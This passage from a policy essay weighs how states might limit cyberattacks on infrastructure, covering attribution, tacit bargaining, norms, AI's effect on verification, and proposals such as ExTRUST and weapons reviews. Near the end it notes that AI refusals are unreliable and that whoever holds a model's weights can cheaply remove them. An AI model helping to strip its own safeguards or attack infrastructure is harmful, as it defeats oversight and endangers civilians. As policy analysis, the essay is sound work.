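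Inspection is also less of a problem for rules that put certain civilian targets off limits, which China-US Focus discusses, than for limits on weapons. The evidence of a breach is in the victim's own computers, so engineers at our electricity company can search their control room for intruders without asking to see anything in Beijing or Washington. They still have to find the intruder, and their government has to identify who sent it. If each step succeeded six times in ten, the chance of both succeeding would be 36%, slightly above the threshold in the first example. These numbers are invented too, but they show that a rule on targets does not need perfect inspection.

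### Spying that looks like an attack

In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Buchanan explains the problem as a version of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself frighten another. A military that wants the option of disrupting a foreign network has to enter it long in advance. States also break into each other's networks for purely defensive reasons, to see what attacks are coming. The victim can only guess at an intruder's purpose, and may guess wrong.

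The case that fits best comes from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* describes in detail. The NSA was trying to stop a group of Chinese hackers it called BYZANTINE CANDOR. NSA hackers broke into five computers the group worked from and found the source code of its tools and information about its future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials. American defenders could then block attacks before they arrived. The purpose was defensive, but a Chinese engineer who discovered the break-in could not have known that, and the same access could have been used to wipe the computers.

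This explains why governments won't ban intrusion altogether, since they would lose some of their own defence, but it does not explain attacks like the one on Poland in December 2025, which went well beyond spying. Governments could ban such attacks and keep their right to spy.

Defence is also a poor reason to enter a water plant's control systems, where there are no foreign hackers to watch. Buchanan feared that a victim might escalate or strike first, but the public American response to Volt Typhoon has so far been mostly warnings and police work. A confrontation over Taiwan might test his fear more severely.

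### Only the honest would comply

Goldsmith quotes Stewart Baker, a former Department of Homeland Security official, who imagined American officers waiting for hours with their fingers over the "return" key while lawyers argued about a treaty's wording. Other countries, meanwhile, would ignore the treaty because they would not expect to get caught. Opinio Juris' *A Cybersecurity Treaty?* (2011) adds that if a state can cheat and deny it, it has reason to negotiate a treaty publicly, since its more scrupulous rivals will obey it.

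The fear of retaliation depends on how sure a victim has to be before it retaliates. Goldsmith imagines an adviser telling the president, "Sir, we are 38 percent sure the Chinese did it." That figure measures confidence about who carried out a single attack, which is different from the one in three that the model requires for p. If the president will act only when advisers are 90 percent sure, p is the chance that investigators reach that level of certainty. It could be very small, even if they usually have a good idea who was responsible.

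Russia's conduct in 2015 fits this explanation. Five months after its expert joined the consensus on the UN norms, hackers linked to its military intelligence service caused Ukraine's first blackout from a cyberattack. Russia denied responsibility and faced few consequences.

American conduct in 2026 fits Baker's explanation less well. The president hinted that American hackers had turned off the lights in Caracas, and a general described cyber operations that disrupted communications in Iran. Both statements would be unlikely if lawyers were holding back American hackers as Baker expected. Lawyers may have approved both operations, since the law permits some attacks on infrastructure in war. If so, legal caution gives the United States less reason to fear a treaty than Baker thought.

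Goldsmith was more even-handed than Baker about which countries were to blame. He cited a 2010 survey by the security company McAfee of technology specialists at infrastructure companies around the world, more of whom worried about attacks from the United States than from any other country. China now makes the same complaint about the United States and supports it with technical reports. Each side expects the other to cheat, which is enough to prevent a deal whether or not either is right.

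### Limits that grow from practice

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argued in *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining* (2018) that norms of restraint would come from repeated contact between hackers rather than from diplomacy, although formal agreements might follow later. They drew on the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that rivals can bargain without talking. Each acts in a recognisable pattern, and the other works out from it where the limits are. This requires no trust, which is useful between enemies. Fischerkeller and Harknett argued that most state hacking already takes place within a tacitly "agreed competition" that stays below the level of war.

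Fischerkeller and Harknett developed the argument with Emily Goldman in a 2022 book, *Cyber Persistence Theory*. The nuclear policy scholar George Perkovich reviewed it in *Prescribing a New Paradigm for Cyber Competition* (2022). If the theory is right, the UN talks have failed to limit state hacking because governments cannot settle by agreement what they are still contesting in practice. The theory is also convenient for US Cyber Command, because it recommends the constant operations that were already the command's strategy. Harknett had worked at the command, and Fischerkeller works at an institute that advises the Pentagon.

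Lawfare published an example that seems to fit. North Korean hackers steal enormous amounts of money, but they have not tried to corrupt the currency itself, for instance by falsifying the records that give it value. Such an attack could bring down the financial system, and both North Korea and the United States appear to treat it as off limits. A simpler explanation is that a thief wants stolen money to keep its value, so North Korea might have behaved the same way even if American hackers had done nothing.

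*A Cyber Persistence Way to Norms* (Fischerkeller 2022) reports two cases that count against the theory that hackers learn limits from contact with their opponents. Both involve botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely, and in both the hackers learned mainly to protect their servers. Cyber Command reportedly disrupted the Trickbot botnet before the 2020 American election, and within two months its operators had built new and better-protected control systems. British and American police disrupted the Dridex botnet in 2015, and it was running again in less than 48 hours, though at a much lower capacity.

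Fischerkeller replies that single operations are too short to change behaviour and that only long campaigns will. He may be right, but this makes the theory difficult to test, because an opponent who stops is evidence that the operations worked, and one who carries on is a reason for more operations. Tacit limits also have to be visible. China can see that American hackers have not blacked out Shanghai, but it cannot see whether they have decided against it or are waiting.

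Fischerkeller makes a better point when he says the UN norms forbid things that states were hardly doing. He wrote that states had attacked infrastructure only in armed conflict, while criminals and others did so in peacetime. The attack on Poland has since made that claim out of date. He preferred the norms of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a nongovernmental group. They cover attacks on election systems, the hijacking of people's devices for botnets, and tampering with products before sale. The commission used the same wording for "state and non-state actors", so its norms contain no exemption for states, but they do not bind any government.

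### Why a norm might still take hold

In *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (2016), the political scientist Martha Finnemore and the lawyer Duncan Hollis give more reason for patience. They start from a standard definition of norms as "collective expectations for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity". A norm therefore needs a group it applies to, a behaviour, a reason the behaviour is right or wrong, and a shared expectation that members will conform.

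The state exemption lies in the first of these. Nearly everyone agrees that blacking out a city for ransom is wrong, because of what people expect of criminals. They agree less about what to expect of an army. A norm against state attacks would require governments to see leaving civilian power alone as part of being a respectable state, as many now see treating wounded enemies. Fischerkeller recalls that the founders of the Red Cross had to persuade commanders that protecting the wounded was compatible with winning wars. Someone would have to make a similar case to the officers who plan cyber operations.

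Finnemore and Hollis also argue that a norm's meaning changes as people apply it, even if its wording stays the same. The UN debates of July 2026 fit this argument, because American and European delegates described the infrastructure norm without its conditions. If they keep doing this long enough, other states may start to hold them to the stricter version.

Trump's remarks about hacking do not fit, because he tells other governments to expect American hacking, which is close to the opposite of a norm. Fischerkeller thinks that persuasion, public shaming and sanctions have all failed with the worst offenders, although the threat of sanctions in 2015 is at least a partial exception. Finnemore and Hollis themselves concede that failure "may even be the dominant outcome". Their theory explains how a norm against hidden access could form, but gives no reason to expect one by any particular date.

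### Does AI make limits harder or easier?

Nuclear weapons inspectors can rely on physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, under which inspectors had to distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. They could measure differences between the warheads. No comparable measurement shows in advance what harm an AI system could do.

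AI also makes hacking cheaper, which raises g, and it makes attribution harder when it removes the human habits that investigators look for, which lowers p. It may also make governments less patient, because a government that expects to be far ahead of everyone else in five years has less to fear from a rival's retaliation after that. Borghard and Lonergan worried in 2018 that a cyber agreement could be out of date as soon as it was signed, and AI models have since improved much faster than any technology they had in mind.

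However, AI development has a physical bottleneck. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that training advanced models takes thousands of highly specialised chips. He concludes that states could reduce verification problems to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before. They would need inspection methods that protect commercial and military secrets, and a basic system already in place, with gaps that governments could close quickly once they wanted to.

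Counting chips would help enforce a limit on building new models much more than a limit on hacking, because a chip count does not show whether a data centre is being used to design medicines or to look for a way into a power grid. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training one, and intelligence services can already download capable models.

The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* offers a more general reason for hope, which is that policing secret nuclear programmes once looked hopeless too. American aircraft carrying radiation sensors detected the first Soviet test in 1949, but better sensors led to treaties only after people devised agreements based on what the sensors could detect. AI could similarly make a rule on targets more practical if it makes defenders much better at finding intruders in their own networks, but a limit on weapons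 would remain as hard to check as before.

AI may also raise c, the harm everybody suffers when everybody hacks, by making power companies and hospitals easier to attack. In the model, a deal can then hold with less detection. This is the most hopeful argument, but it requires the harm to grow faster than the gain from hacking. The two may well rise together, because a state that wants to threaten its rival's grid gains more when the threat gets worse.

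For now, the case that AI makes limits harder is better supported. Cheaper intrusions and disappearing clues have already appeared in real attacks, while most of the verification methods that would make limits easier have yet to be built. This could change if defenders' ability to find intruders improves faster than attackers' ability to hide.

### Proposals for demonstrating restraint

Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Confidence Building Measures*, suggest that states reassure each other when arms control is "a bridge too far". Hotlines and published doctrine are forms of reassurance that require no inspection and reveal no tools, but a government can publish a restrained doctrine and follow a different one.

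*ExTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023), by computer scientists in Germany, sets out a more ambitious design. It starts from the premise that rival states are probably keeping some of the same software flaws secret. A flaw that both know about is less valuable to each, because either could use it or lose control of it, and both are exposed to it. If they knew which flaws they shared, they might agree to report them and get them fixed, but neither will show the other its list.

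In ExTRUST, each state describes every flaw in a standard form that gives the product, the type of weakness and the faulty function. The states then compare their lists by multi-party computation, a cryptographic method for calculating a result from several secret inputs without revealing them. They learn only which entries match. The system needs no trusted central authority and is meant to protect an honest state even if all the others cheat. The designers also rejected secure chips because states would have to trust the country that made them.

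Suppose the United States and China both know of a flaw in the controllers that our electricity company uses. ExTRUST would report the match, both could tell the manufacturer, and the company would be safer without either side revealing anything else. AI strengthens the case for this idea because it makes such overlaps more likely.

ExTRUST's weak point is that it relies on how states describe the flaws they know. Reinhold and colleagues admit that two states might describe the same flaw differently and miss a match, or describe two different flaws identically and get a false match. A state can also leave its best flaws off the list. Even if every state took part honestly, ExTRUST would shrink the stockpiles only where they overlap. It would leave the flaws that only one state knows, which are the ones that state values most.

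In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine the larger problem of how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to destroy them. Much of their analysis applies to hacking. A government that breaks a public promise loses some reputation, but they doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking one made to a foreign adversary. Spending money to look peaceful doesn't help either, because an aggressive state would gladly spend the same amount if this kept its rivals quiet until it was ready.

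They are more hopeful about deposits that a state gets back if it keeps its word and loses if it cheats. In the model, a deposit worth 9 would double what a cheat stands to lose and cut the required chance of detection from one in three to one in six. But someone both sides trust would have to hold the money and decide whether a state had cheated, which brings back the problem of attribution. The deposit would also have to grow with the prize, and Patell and Guest warn that a state that expects overwhelming power may not care about sums that look enormous today.

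They also consider building restraint into AI models. A developer could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model's specification, the document that sets out how the model should behave. If it worked, the model would refuse to attack a foreign power station even when the developer's own government asked, so the rule against hacking would have no exemption for states. But developers cannot yet make refusals fully reliable, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals. Rivals would also have to believe that the government had no secret model without the rule.

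Nayak and colleagues propose measures that a government could adopt alone. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires its members to review new weapons for compliance with the law of war. Nayak and colleagues want such reviews for any AI system that chooses its own targets and attacks them without a person's approval. The reviewers would include at least one independent expert on AI governance, and the state would deposit their findings with the Red Cross within 90 days after the system is ready for use. A legislature would also have to authorise any such system permitted to attack civilian targets.

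A rival would still have to take the reviewing state's word for much of this, and the United States has never ratified the protocol. The proposals also exclude operations in which a person approves each step, so they would cover little of what Volt Typhoon is accused of. But a government could adopt them without waiting for a treaty or showing its tools to an enemy. According to Nayak and colleagues, no state has yet publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon.
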